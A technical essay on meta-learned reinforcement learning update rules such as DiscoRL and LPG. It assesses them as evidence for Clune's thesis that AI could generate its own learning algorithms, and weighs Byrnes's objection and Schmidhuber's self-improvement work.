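# Meta-learned learning rules as evidence for AI-generating algorithms and automated AI research

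## The claim that AI can learn its own learning algorithms

An update rule, or learning rule, is the procedure that turns an AI system's experience into changes in its parameters, the numbers that determine what the system does. Researchers usually write these rules by hand, after years of theory and experiment. Meta-learning is an attempt to automate that work. An outer search trains many systems with a candidate rule, scores how well they do, and adjusts the rule to raise the score. The idea is decades old. Its most prominent product so far is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind presented in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. DiscoRL outperforms many hand-designed rules on a variety of benchmarks.

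Such rules are of interest beyond their benchmark results because they bear on a thesis about where general AI will come from. *AI-GAs* (2019), by the computer scientist Jeff Clune, argues that general AI (roughly, AI at least as smart as humans) may come from an algorithm that learns by itself how to produce it, and that this could happen before engineers assemble general AI from parts they designed. Such an algorithm would have to produce, among other things, a learning rule that nobody wrote. How strongly a discovered rule supports the thesis depends on what the search does and on what people still supply to it.

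### Reinforcement learning and its update rules

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, called the agent, to obtain more reward by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation from its environment and chooses an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, along with the next observation. The agent's policy is the mapping from observations to actions. In a video game, the observation might be the screen, the action a joystick move, and the reward the change in score. The agent has to learn which moves are good from the score alone, and a good move may not raise the score until hundreds of steps later.

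To compare courses of action, researchers add up the rewards that follow a given moment and give the later ones less weight. The sum is the return:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours the quicker route. A value function predicts the return the agent will collect from a given point on. An agent with a good value function can judge a move before the game ends by checking whether the move led to a position with a higher predicted return.

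The agent has to learn those predictions too. The return has a convenient property: G_t = r_t + γ G_{t+1}, so the return from now on equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a class of methods that Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, introduced, makes an update rule out of this identity. Let V(s) be the prediction in state s, r the reward that follows, and s′ the next state. After each step the agent makes the change

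V(s) ← V(s) + α (r + γV(s′) − V(s)).

The target is r + γV(s′), and the step size α sets how far the prediction moves towards it. Suppose the agent predicted a return of 10, then received a reward of 1 and reached a state where it predicts a return of 12. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, which is 1.8 above the old prediction. With α = 0.1, the prediction rises to 10.18. The agent uses its later prediction to correct the earlier one before it knows the final outcome.

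Bootstrapping means training a prediction towards a target that contains the agent's own later predictions. Both predictions are poor early in training, but the target also includes a real reward at every step. When the agent keeps a separate entry for each state, the predictions are guaranteed to converge to the expected return. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* calls TD learning the most central and novel idea in reinforcement learning.

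That line of algebra contains many human decisions. People chose γ and α, and they chose to look one step ahead rather than five steps or to the end of the game. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) treats the length of the look-ahead as an adjustable parameter, λ. At λ = 0 the target is the one-step target above, at λ = 1 it contains only rewards the agent received, and values in between mix the two. A short look-ahead relies more on predictions that may be wrong, while a long one is more affected by chance events in a particular game. People had also already decided that the rule should predict the expected return.

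The policy changes in much the same way. In the widely used actor-critic methods, the rule compares the return that followed an action with the return the value function had predicted, and makes the action more probable if the actual return was higher. In general, then, an RL update rule sets targets for the agent's predictions and policy, and specifies how far to move them towards those targets.

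On this view, the rule can include things that no textbook contains. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a policy and a vector of 30 outputs with no assigned meaning. A learned rule had to supply the targets for both. Any use for the vector, such as working like a value function, had to come from the search for that rule.

### The inner and the outer loop

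Let θ stand for the agent's parameters, η for the parameters of the rule, and τ for a stretch of experience. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, every update has the form

θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η).

For TD learning, η might contain just γ and λ. When the rule is a neural network, as in DiscoRL, η contains all of the network's weights, and f can be much more complex than any equation a person would write.

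The inner loop is the agent's own learning, in which θ changes again and again under a given rule. The outer loop changes η. It runs many agents in many environments and looks for the rule that leaves them with the most reward. Oh and colleagues wrote the aim in 2020 as

η* = arg max over η of E(G),

where G is the return an agent collects at the end of its training. The average E runs over the agents' random starting parameters and over the meta-training environments, the tasks on which the outer loop scores and improves the rule. The quantity being maximized is the meta-objective. It contains no mention of value functions, look-ahead or any other concept from the textbooks. A rule scores well if agents that learn with it end up collecting a lot of reward, by whatever means.

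How does the outer loop know which way to change η? One option is to try random variations and keep the better ones, which is roughly what evolutionary methods do. The route that led to DiscoRL uses calculus. The rule affects the result only through the agent it trains, so the chain rule applies:

dJ/dη = (∂J/∂θ′) · (dθ′/dη).

J is the meta-objective, measured on the updated agent. The factor ∂J/∂θ′ is how much J changes when the agent's parameters change slightly, and dθ′/dη is how much those parameters change when the rule changes slightly. Their product is the meta-gradient, and the outer loop moves η a small step along it. The environment can remain a black box because standard RL techniques estimate ∂J/∂θ′ from sampled play. Xu and colleagues measure J on fresh experience collected after the update, so fitting the agent to the data used in the update does not by itself raise J.

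A single update rarely shows what a rule is worth. Over a series of updates, each new θ depends on η directly and also by way of the θ before it:

dθ′/dη = (I + ∂f/∂θ) · dθ/dη + ∂f/∂η,

where I is the identity matrix. The last term is the rule's immediate effect on the current update, and the rest carries forward its effects on all the earlier ones. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), for instance, the meta-gradient runs back through several updates to the agent before it reaches η.

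This is computationally demanding because it needs every intermediate version of the agent, so researchers shorten the chain of updates. Xu and colleagues let the older effects fade, and in the extreme case counted only the latest update. In 2020, Oh and colleagues used a sliding window shorter than the agent's lifetime. The shortcut probably biases the search, because an outer loop that scores an agent after a few updates gives little credit to rules whose benefits come late, such as one that makes agents explore patiently before they settle on a strategy.

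Meta-gradients are one kind of outer loop. Clune lists evolutionary algorithms and Bayesian optimization as alternatives. A language model can also propose rules as code, which a scoring loop then keeps or discards. Which of these works best is far from settled. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of comparisons between the methods.

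### How training tasks leave their mark on a rule

An example simple enough to solve by hand shows how an outer loop changes a learning rule. An agent has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and its task is to reduce a score called the loss, ½c(θ − 1)². The loss is lowest at θ = 1 whatever the value of c, a constant that sets how steeply the loss rises on either side. The agent takes one step of gradient descent, which subtracts the slope of the loss times a step size η from θ. The slope at 0 is −c, so the step moves θ to ηc. The outer loop can change only η.

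If c = 1, the best step size is 1, which puts θ exactly on target. If c = 2, the best step size is 0.5. Using a step size of 1 on the c = 2 task moves θ past the target to 2, as far from the target as it started. The loss is 1 both before and after the step, so a rule that is perfect for one task brings no improvement on a neighbouring task.

Now let the outer loop train on both tasks equally. After the step the loss is ½c(ηc − 1)². By the chain rule its derivative with respect to η is c(ηc − 1), the slope at the new θ, times c, the rate at which θ grows with η. At η = 0.75 that comes to −0.25 for the c = 1 task and +2 for the c = 2 task, so one task favours a larger step and the other a smaller one. The two balance where

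(η − 1) + 4(2η − 1) = 0,

which gives η = 5/9, or about 0.56. The agent then reaches 0.56 on the gentle task and 1.11 on the steep one. It hits the target on neither. The compromise lies nearer to what the steep task needs because mistakes there cost more.

The step size η = 5/9 is fitted to these two tasks, but the rule uses it on every task. On a new task with c = 4, the step overshoots to 2.22 and the loss rises from 2 to almost 3, so the agent would have done better not to learn. The loss rises for every c above 3.6. Adding the c = 4 task to the training set fixes the problem on that task by shrinking η to 21/73, about 0.29, but the agent then learns more slowly on the gentle task, covering 29 percent of the distance instead of 56.

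A more flexible rule could escape the compromise by memorizing the answer. "Add 1 to θ, whatever the slope" is perfect on all of these tasks but useless when the target isn't 1. Real discovery experiments face the same danger, and Oh and colleagues designed their 2020 rule to guard against it. The rule receives rewards, the probability of the chosen action and the agent's own predictions, but not the observations or the list of possible actions, so it has no direct way to store facts about a particular game.

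The researchers also had trouble with learning rates. When the agents' learning rate was too large for one environment and too small for another, the two environments produced contradictory meta-gradients, and meta-training became unstable. To address this, they used a separate procedure to tune the learning rate for each environment during the search. On new environments, people had to choose it by hand, as they do for ordinary algorithms. The finished rule beat A2C, a standard hand-designed actor-critic method, on most of its meta-training environments but did worse than A2C on Atari video games overall. The researchers attributed this pattern to specialization.

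A rule can also reflect what its training tasks left out. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) examines a rule that is learned in single-agent environments and then has to work with a teammate that is also learning. Each agent's updates change the problem the other faces, and single-agent meta-training doesn't prepare a rule for that.

### Clune's two paths and three pillars

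Clune contrasts his proposal with the "manual path", which he considers the implicit plan of most AI research. Researchers on this path discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and later work out how to combine them. His incomplete list has dozens of candidate blocks, including value functions, discount factors, learning rates and optimizers such as Adam. He considers combining them a Herculean job because blocks interact, so a version that works well with some blocks fails with others, and a machine made of hundreds of opaque learned parts would be very hard to debug. The notable attempts up to 2019 had combined between six and thirteen blocks.

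The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), which learns by itself how to produce general AI. Clune bases it on three pillars: meta-learning architectures (automatically searching for the layout of the neural networks), meta-learning the learning algorithms themselves, and automatically generating effective learning environments, including the reward that defines success in each. Clune thought generating environments was the hardest and least studied of the three. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) see attention shifting toward it but still call research on it very sparse, although they cite Clune's own paper for this.

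People would still choose some ingredients, such as the kinds of artificial neuron available to the search, but his hypothesis is that an AI-GA needs fewer of these than the manual path does. On balance he expects the AI-GA path to succeed first, for reasons he draws from the history of machine learning and from biological evolution. He is highly uncertain about this, and he expects manual work to produce the more useful systems in the near to middle term. The outcome depends heavily on computing power, which AI-GAs would need in enormous quantities. He also considers the AI-GA path more dangerous than the manual one.

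Clune allows that the manual path might require only a few simple building blocks from which everything else can be learned, and he says this would validate the AI-GA approach. On that reading, very little could count against his thesis, because any success that came from simple ingredients and a great deal of learning would support it. The thesis can therefore be tested only in smaller pieces.

Discovered RL rules are directly relevant to one pillar, the learning of learning algorithms. In 2020, Oh and colleagues likened their goal to Clune's and added that they wanted a learned rule to transfer to entirely different domains. This goal separates their work from the two families of meta-learning Clune had mainly described. In one, the search finds good starting weights, and a conventional rule then trains the network. In the other, a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory, learns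 new tasks through its internal activity alone. What the search learns in both families belongs to a particular network, whereas an update rule like DiscoRL's is a separate object that researchers can freeze, give to a new agent and test.

People still largely control the other two pillars. DeepMind's researchers picked DiscoRL's meta-training environments from existing benchmarks, beginning with a standard set of 57 Atari games. *GREMLIN* (2026) goes further by applying DiscoRL's discovery procedure to generated games, though on a much smaller budget. Even within the learning-algorithm pillar, people decide what form the rule can take, what information it receives, what the meta-objective rewards and which algorithm runs the outer loop. The search fills in one part of a system that people designed. That part can be large, and filling it in well is a real achievement, but even the most successful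 rule would not show whether a search could design the rest of the system.

### Three claims to test

People who discuss AI that learns its own learning algorithms tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence, here called parity, replacement and compounding.

Parity is the claim that a search can find a rule as good as the best ones people have written. To test it, researchers would freeze the rule, train new agents with it on tasks not used in meta-training, and train other agents on the same tasks with the strongest hand-designed rules. Both groups would need equal experience and equally careful tuning. *GREMLIN*, for example, freezes each rule, trains new agents for 4 million interactions, with an early measurement at 500,000, and includes DQN as a baseline. But DQN dates from the mid-2010s, so beating it does not show that a rule matches the best hand-designed ones.

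An advantage that appears only on the meta-training tasks, or that disappears once someone tunes the baseline properly, would count against parity. But because the claim is about what is possible, one clean success would establish it for the tasks in question, while a failure might mean only that the search was too small or used too few environments.

The replacement claim is that discovered rules take over from hand-designed ones as computing power grows. Oh and colleagues lean towards it, suggesting from DiscoRL's results that automated methods may lead the design of RL algorithms in future. Matching hand-designed rules isn't enough to support the claim, because even an excellent rule may save less computation than was used to find it. *GREMLIN* calculates that the version of DiscoRL trained on Atari reached its best form after about 600 million steps in each of 57 games, or about 34.2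 billion in total. If the rule saved 100 million steps per agent trained with it (an invented figure), it would take 342 agents to save as many steps as the search used. The true number of agents would be higher, since a step of meta-training takes more computation than an ordinary one.

The strongest evidence for replacement would be that developers who train large systems, and can afford either kind of rule, switch to discovered rules and keep using them. Weaker evidence would be that discovered rules improve faster with computing power than hand-designed rules do with the same resources plus human ingenuity. If well-funded developers keep writing their rules by hand for many years while the cost of search falls, that counts against the claim. A few years of this would count for less, because Clune himself expects the manual path to lead for some time, and engineers may pass over a better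 rule just because it is unfamiliar or hard to debug.

Compounding, the claim that each discovery makes the next one easier, is the strongest of the three and the easiest to confuse with returns on added resources. Clune's account needs something like this, since he describes the AI-GA path as an attempt to set off a runaway process. Suppose that successive searches each yield an improvement of the same size, and that each needs q times the resources of the one before. With q = 0.5, an endless series of improvements needs only twice the resources of the first. With q = 1.5, the fifth already needs about five times the resources of the first, and progress continues only if someone keeps supplying more. We can't infer q from a rule that improves as researchers add computing power and environments, because that can happen even if each discovery is harder than the last.

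To support the claim that gains compound, an experiment would have to feed a discovery back into the search, for example by using a discovered rule in the outer loop, and then show that the next search reaches a given quality with less compute. This would have to hold over several rounds without extra human help. One early result hints that this could work. The rule that Oh and colleagues found in 2020 outperformed, on most of its training environments, the kind of algorithm that had driven the search for it. But the outer loop in that work remained a hand-designed policy gradient. Gains that shrink from round to round, or that keep requiring new engineering from people, would count against the claim.

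The step from the 2020 rule to DiscoRL is not an example of compounding. Oh and colleagues started DiscoRL's search from a randomly initialized network, so none of its weights came from the earlier rule. They credit the larger scale to a series of engineering improvements, all made by people.

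## Arguments from the history of machine learning and from evolution

Clune made his forecast six years before DiscoRL, so he couldn't cite results like it. He argued from the history of machine learning, biological evolution, the difficulty of combining many hand-made parts, and the growth of computing power. These arguments somewhat support the idea that AI will learn its own learning rules, but most of them support a rival prediction about as well, that people will write a short, general rule and let it learn everything else.

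### From learned features to learned rules

Clune's clearest precedent is computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision directly, which worked badly. They then wrote feature detectors, procedures that turn an image into numbers describing its edges and textures, and trained learning algorithms to use those numbers. HOG, for example, counts how many edges run in each direction in each patch of the image, while SIFT picks out distinctive points and describes their surroundings. From about 2012, researchers had enough data and computing power to train networks on the whole task, from pixels to labels, and the features these networks learned worked better than the hand-made ones. The same shift happened in speech recognition and translation.

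Applied to learning rules, the argument runs:

1. Learned components replace hand-made ones once researchers have enough computing power and data.
2. Learning rules are hand-made components like any other.
3. Researchers will eventually have enough computing power and data to learn them.

Therefore, learned rules will replace hand-made ones.

The argument's weak point is its claim that learning rules are like other components. In vision, learning replaced people's knowledge about images, but people still wrote the learning rule and designed the networks' convolutional layout. This history therefore fits the rival prediction equally well.

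Getting feedback on a feature detector also takes much less computation than getting feedback on a learning rule. Every labelled image corrects the detector a little, while a rule gets a score only after an agent has trained with it. If each agent trains for 4 million interactions, as in *GREMLIN*, a million scores take 4 trillion interactions. Meta-gradients reduce the computation needed, but they favour rules that improve performance quickly.

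Architecture search is a closer precedent. It tries out layouts for a neural network and has to train a network to judge each one, so its computing demands are much like those of a search for learning rules. In 2019 it held the record on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that human designers had worked on for years, and Clune thought it reasonable to assume that search would replace design by hand in the coming years and decades. But people designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, so architecture search has so far followed the trend less closely than vision did.

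### The Bitter Lesson and growing compute

Clune also expects AI-GAs to win because they can use as much computing power as they are given, and he cites Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) in support. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge about words, phonemes and the vocal tract. According to Sutton, built-in knowledge helps at first but its benefits level off, while general methods keep improving as the cost of computation falls.

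Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" would favour AI-GAs over the manual path only if hand-written learning rules made worse use of additional computation than learned ones. None of its examples shows this. In chess and speech recognition, search and learning procedures written by people outperformed methods built on human knowledge of the domain. Sutton advises researchers to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", and a hand-designed learning rule is a meta-method in this sense.

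The bitter lesson might also apply to RL rules, since they contain people's ideas about how learning ought to work, and those ideas might be as dispensable as theories of chess. There is a little evidence for this. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of actor-critic agents, *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, in which general techniques for stabilizing gradient-based learning did significantly better than improvements specific to RL. But people designed the general techniques too. Sutton himself has not turned to a search for learning rules. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he recently co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. It says he hopes to stop them forgetting old skills by using the ideas behind continual backprop, a learning algorithm that he and Javed already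 have.

Clune grants that the manual path uses computation more efficiently, which gives it an advantage while computation is scarce. If vastly more computation became available overnight, he would be much more confident that AI-GAs would produce general AI first. In 2019, he left open whether enough would become available before the manual path succeeded.

The forecast is very sensitive to how much computing power an AI-GA needs. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it needs a million times as much as today's largest projects use, and that the available power grows tenfold every three years. The AI-GA then becomes feasible in 18 years. If researchers find shortcuts that cut the requirement by a factor of a thousand, it becomes feasible in nine. Whether the manual path succeeds first could depend on this requirement, which nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude.

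### Self-improving programs since 1987

In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) traces the idea of learning to learn through his own work, beginning with his diploma thesis. The thesis used genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by varying them and keeping the better ones. Schmidhuber applied the method to itself, so that a higher level of evolution searched for better ways to evolve programs, with further levels above that one. He calls these the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good had written about an intelligence explosion in the 1960s but gave no algorithm for producing one.

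In 1994 Schmidhuber proposed an agent that has a single life and is never reset. Its policy is a probability distribution over programs, some of which change that distribution. The agent's way of learning is therefore part of its policy, and it can modify how it modifies itself. A surrounding procedure keeps only the changes that raise the agent's reward per unit of time. A change's value is hard to judge because an early change may be valuable only for the later changes it makes possible. The Gödel machine, which he developed from 2003 on, applies a stricter test, rewriting its own code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is an improvement. Schlak (2026) notes in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that such proofs are hard to construct, which makes the machine extremely difficult to build in practice.

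DiscoRL is more modest than any of these systems, because nothing improves its outer loop. Schmidhuber reserves the term "true" recursive self-improvement for programs that can rewrite their own learning algorithm in any computable way. His systems were attempts at compounding, while DiscoRL's results are mainly evidence about parity.

Schmidhuber estimates that computation cost about 100 million times more in 1987 than it does now, so it's understandable that his early systems stayed small. But self-modifying programs still haven't overtaken hand-designed learning rules, even though computation is now so much cheaper. Either they need far more computation still, or they lack something else, such as a good way to assign credit over long chains of changes. We can't tell which from the history, but "just wait for more compute" is a less convincing argument for an idea this old than for a new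 one.

### Evolution as an existence proof

Clune's most direct argument is from biological evolution. Natural selection is a simple process with no understanding of what it makes, yet it produced the human mind, so a simple outer loop can produce general intelligence. Clune adds that this is the only approach we know can work, because it has already produced human intelligence.

The argument shows that such a process is possible, but not that people have enough computation to run one. Clune says that evolution used unfathomable amounts of computation. He hopes researchers can identify what made evolution productive and reproduce it without "a planet-sized computer". He predicts that this will reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude, but he estimates neither the original amount nor the size of the reduction, so we can't say whether the remaining amount is feasible.

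The computation needed to imitate evolution is even harder to estimate because evolution may have been lucky to produce intelligence on Earth. Intelligent creatures wondering about their origins would find that evolution had succeeded on their planet whether it succeeds on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion. If the rate is one in a trillion, imitating Earth's history might also mean running a great many failed attempts.

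Two differences between evolution and meta-learning weaken this objection. Each life gives evolution very little information, mainly how many descendants an organism leaves, while a meta-gradient indicates how to change every parameter of a learning rule. Engineers can also optimize directly for intelligence, which evolution did not do.

Clune, however, thinks that aiming directly would usually fail. In an example he borrows from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, selecting bacteria by their IQ scores would not make them intelligent, because every bacterium scores zero. Even when scores vary, a search that follows them tends to get stuck on a mediocre solution. He therefore prefers open-ended search, which keeps generating new challenges along with agents that can solve them. Evolution's success is limited evidence about DiscoRL, because DiscoRL uses a different kind of process, a search that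 raises a fixed score on tasks that people chose.

### Byrnes's objection

Most human learning also happens within a lifetime rather than through evolution. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) therefore proposes a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, another name for general AI). He compares the genome to source code, learning over a lifetime to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. Programmers write the source code, so no part of AI development corresponds to evolution. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has over 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes concedes that a count of synapses is a poor measure of stored information, but he still concludes that people learn almost everything they know during their lives. On this comparison, human intelligence is evidence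 that a compact learning algorithm works when given a lot of experience, and people might be able to write such an algorithm.

Byrnes argues against a scenario in which an automated search does most of the design work, people don't understand the algorithm it finds, and that algorithm is a complete AGI that no longer needs the search. He does expect automated search to be useful for tuning a few settings in an algorithm that people wrote.

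His main argument is that automated search is best suited to finding algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier qualifies because it runs thousands of times a second, and nobody could write down everything needed to recognize a truck. He considers learning algorithms a poor fit because they may occupy a supercomputer for weeks and rest on a few simple principles, such as gradient descent.

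The length of each trial matters because the search for a learning rule has to try so many candidates. Byrnes guesses that an early AGI would need at least weeks or months to build its understanding of the world from scratch. Suppose each trial takes a month and the developers can test a thousand rules at once. Finding out which rule did best yields about 10 bits of information. Ten years of monthly rounds yield about 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes, which is roughly two lines of code. Programmers who studied the results would learn much more from each round.

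A third consideration is speed. An algorithm found inside a neural network has to sort a list by multiplying matrices, while a programmer who knew that the algorithm needed sorting would use the computer's fast built-in operations. Byrnes thinks the difference in speed could be many orders of magnitude.

The calculation about information is a much weaker argument against discovered RL rules if a search can use small, fast agents and the rule then works for large ones. Meta-gradients also weaken it, because they extract far more than 10 bits from a batch of runs. Whether rules transfer from small worlds to large ones is an empirical question, and much depends on the answer. The point about speed matters less for a rule like DiscoRL's, because people still write the code that runs the agent.

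Byrnes also argued from the track record that humans had invented every well-known learning algorithm and that, as far as he knew, meta-learning that went beyond adjusting human designs had not led to state-of-the-art results. That has changed since DiscoRL. Its rule falls somewhere between his two categories, because people set the framework but the search did far more than tune a few settings that people understand.

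Byrnes's claim that learning algorithms are simple is harder to assess. An algorithm can be short and still take decades to find, and Byrnes expects AGI to need learning algorithms that nobody has invented yet. A search could help find those even if they were easy to write down afterwards. Still, his argument seems to me the better guide to where most of the design work will come from, and it is compatible with a search that starts from human designs.

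### The problem of combining parts

Clune also argues that the manual path may need dozens or hundreds of interacting parts, which would be hard to combine. With 30 optional parts, there are 435 pairs that might interact and over a billion possible combinations. He adds that research rewards small teams that publish several papers a year, while assembling general AI from these parts might take a very large team years or decades, on the scale of the Apollo program. Small teams could start on AI-GAs straight away.

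Engineers, though, start from a system that works and add to it, rather than searching blindly through combinations. Byrnes points to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which combined several kinds of network with supervised learning and several RL techniques. People wrote every aspect of its learning algorithm, except perhaps the values of some settings. The parts of an AI-GA also interact, since a rule that works well with one architecture and one set of environments may fail with others. A search can handle such interactions automatically, but every trial takes compute.

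The argument depends most on the number of parts, and that is where later events have been least kind to it.

### What happened after 2019

Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text. They learn grammar, translation, factual knowledge and programming from that training, without anyone coding these in by hand. To this extent, the trend Clune described has continued, on a scale few people expected in 2019.

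But people designed the parts that do the learning. LeCun (2026) recalls that attention mechanisms, which direct a network to the most relevant data, came out of Yoshua Bengio's lab, and that the paper "Attention Is All You Need" then introduced the transformer. People also chose next-word prediction as the objective and wrote the procedure that adjusts the parameters. A fairly short list of hand-designed components produced much more capable systems than one would expect from a forecast that dozens or hundreds would be needed.

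Byrnes can cite most of this as support for his view. He had already called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, great evidence that learning algorithms that people understand can acquire a common-sense picture of the world. Clune can fairly reply that he expected the manual path to lead for some time. He also argues that success with a few simple ingredients would vindicate AI-GAs too, but this is a weaker defense because it counts even the outcome Byrnes predicted as a win for Clune.

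What language models do after training supports his argument better. Given a few examples in its prompt, a model can often learn a new task without any change to its parameters. Nobody wrote the procedure it uses. Training acted as an outer loop that produced a learner, much as in the recurrent networks that Clune described in 2019. Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large models increasingly reproduce behaviour for which researchers used to devise special training schemes, but they find it hard to tell how much of this is genuine meta-learning. Byrnes anticipated this argument but gave it limited weight, because GPT-3 could not keep expanding its knowledge indefinitely without further training. This kind of learning works alongside the hand-written training rule and has not replaced it.

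Sutton doesn't think language models are what his essay called for. He told Sequoia Capital that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the scalable method is to learn from experience, by trying things and seeing what works. Language models learn first from what people have written, so they are an awkward example for anyone who wants AI to do without human knowledge.

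Clune has kept his thesis but now gives more importance to human data. In the slides for a later talk, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, he repeats that learned solutions ultimately outperform hand-designed ones, adds RL algorithms to the examples, and still calls AI-GAs likely to be the fastest path. He had suggested in 2019 that an AI-GA might draw on the internet. In the slides, he proposes learning from "giant human datasets" as the way to manage without a planet-sized computer, and in the abstract of another talk, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, he names this sort of pre-training as a likely essential ingredient.

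Clune's main example is an agent for the video game Minecraft. It first learned to imitate people from about 70,000 hours of online video. It then learned through reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a person about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Random exploration would almost never find such a sequence. Clune accepts that meta-learning from scratch could in theory solve problems like this, but says "it might take forever".

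This makes the AI-GA path much more practical but somewhat weakens the original argument for it. Evolution had no human data to start from, so it no longer shows that the method Clune now proposes can work. The method also begins with models whose abilities come from hand-written learning rules. By July 2026, Clune had co-founded a company to pursue self-improving AI, and Schlak reports that he put the chance of achieving it at around 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five. If a language model trained with a hand-written rule goes on to write a better one, Byrnes will have been right that people would get that far by writing the rules themselves, and Clune will have been right that AI would then improve on them.

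## Early discovery experiments, 2018 to 2023

The RL experiments of 2018 to 2023 largely support Byrnes's point about the track record of meta-learning, since none produced a rule that beat the best hand-designed ones across a standard benchmark. They also repeatedly rediscovered things people already knew. But they showed that a search can find a working update rule, and that the rule can sometimes train agents on tasks very unlike those in the search.

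### Learned losses

Most early searches were for a loss function, which determines most of the update rule for an agent that learns by gradient descent. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network as the loss. The network takes in the agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps of experience and outputs a number, and the agent adjusts its policy to reduce that number.

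Their outer loop used evolution strategies, which need no gradient through the agent's learning. In each of 5,000 rounds, they made 64 randomly altered versions of the loss network, trained four agents from scratch with each, and moved the network's parameters towards the alterations that gave the highest final returns. To give the search a starting point, they mixed in a hand-designed loss and gradually phased it out over the first 500 rounds.

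The tasks came in families of simulated robots. In one family, the gravity, friction and body mass of a one-legged hopper varied from task to task. On new tasks from the same family, agents learned faster and reached higher returns with the evolved loss than with PPO, a widely used hand-designed method. In four of the families, the evolved loss did not receive the reward as an input. The search had used rewards to shape the loss, which could then score a hopper's movements without them. The loss therefore contained a good deal of information about the task, a milder case of a rule that memorizes the answer.

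The loss had some generality. During the search, a four-legged "ant" only ever had goals to its right, but the loss could still train ants to reach goals on their left. A recurrent network that had learned to learn on the same tasks kept walking the wrong way. When Houthooft and colleagues trained hoppers for longer than the search had, however, performance declined and then collapsed. They fixed this by including partly trained agents in the search. They conceded that their method "gains on performance by losing on generality" and that a loss evolved for ants would probably be useless for Space Invaders.

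The search also took a great deal of computation. For a simulated arm, 256 parallel workers each ran about 196 million steps, for a total of about 50 billion. A single agent on that task trains for 65,536 steps, so the search used as much experience as training about 766,000 agents. A rule that works on only one family of tasks is unlikely to save enough training to make up for that.

Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, reduced the cost enormously. Their method, MetaGenRL, also learns a neural loss, but it improves the loss with a meta-gradient. It relies on a critic, a value function Q(s, a) that predicts the return after action a in state s. The agent takes one gradient step on the learned loss, the critic estimates how good the changed policy's actions are, and the outer loop follows the derivative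 of that estimate:

∇_α Q(s, π_φ′(s)), where φ′ = φ − ∇_φ L_α.

Here α stands for the parameters of the loss L, and φ for those of the policy π. Testing a change to the loss does not require training an agent to the end. A typical search used 12 million interactions, shared among 20 agents. When Kirsch and colleagues ran the 2018 evolutionary method with a billion interactions, it still failed to find a good loss for their tasks.

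They also tested each loss on tasks that differed much more from its meta-training environments. These are the average returns on tasks the search had not used:

| Test task | Meta-training environments | MetaGenRL | PPO | DDPG/TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Lunar lander, cheetah | 2,363 | 1,894 | 2,718 |
| Cheetah | Lunar lander, hopper, walker, ant | 3,106 | 1,455 | 8,315 |
| Lunar lander | Cheetah, hopper | 18 | 187 | 288 |

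The learned loss beat PPO on two of the three tasks but scored below DDPG/TD3, the hand-designed methods from which Kirsch and colleagues had built MetaGenRL, on all three. Adding two more walking robots to the meta-training set lowered the lunar lander score from 18 to −148. The extra robots may have made the loss more specialized for walking.

People still supplied the value function, which learned by ordinary TD learning. When Kirsch and colleagues removed its estimates from the inputs to the loss, new agents made no meaningful progress. The search had therefore found only part of an update rule, a way to change the policy given good predictions. (Learned optimizers leave even more in place, because they keep a hand-written loss and alter only how the agent follows its gradient.)

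### Learning what to predict

In 2020, Oh and colleagues found a rule called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), which had to supply the predictions as well, by making use of the 30 unlabelled numbers that each agent output. The meta-training environments were 15 toy tasks, mostly grid worlds in which the agent collected objects with positive or negative rewards. In the rest, the agent's first action determined a reward that arrived only at the end of the episode. Agents updated every 20 steps, but most episodes lasted 20 to 2,000 steps, so a good rule needed some way to predict future rewards.

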